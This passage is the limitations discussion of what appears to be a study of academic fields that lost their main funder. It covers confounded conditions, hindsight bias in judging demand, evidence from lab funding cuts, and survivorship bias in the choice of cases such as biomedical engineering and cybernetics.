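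The favourable conditions also tend to occur together. Biomedical engineering had posts, a successor, long notice and eager students, so we can't tell which of them it needed. Each can also produce the others. Universities create posts where they expect students, and a government agency is more likely to take over a field that already has strong departments. A field with strong demand but no posts, successor or warning would be a better test. None of the twelve fits. AI safety in 2022 comes closest, but it had a rich funder ready to help.

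The demand column is especially doubtful because hindsight makes signs of demand easier to notice in fields that grew than in fields that closed. A fair test would need a measure of demand from before the funder withdrew, such as student enrolments or job advertisements.

The studies of laboratories have better comparisons, but they cover NIH delays and temporary federal cuts, which affected some researchers while the rest of science carried on. People who lost their jobs could look for work in other labs. When a field's main funder leaves, other employers in the field may be dismissing staff too. The published effects could therefore understate the harm to a patron-built field, although they come mostly from laboratory science and may not apply to think tanks.

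The choice of cases probably makes survival look more common than it is. Departments keep archives and scholarly societies commission histories, so a field that lasted is much easier to study than one that vanished with its grants. Even cybernetics, the clearest institutional failure in the table, left famous members and a society to record what happened. A fairer sample would take every field a foundation funded in a single year and trace each one for several decades.
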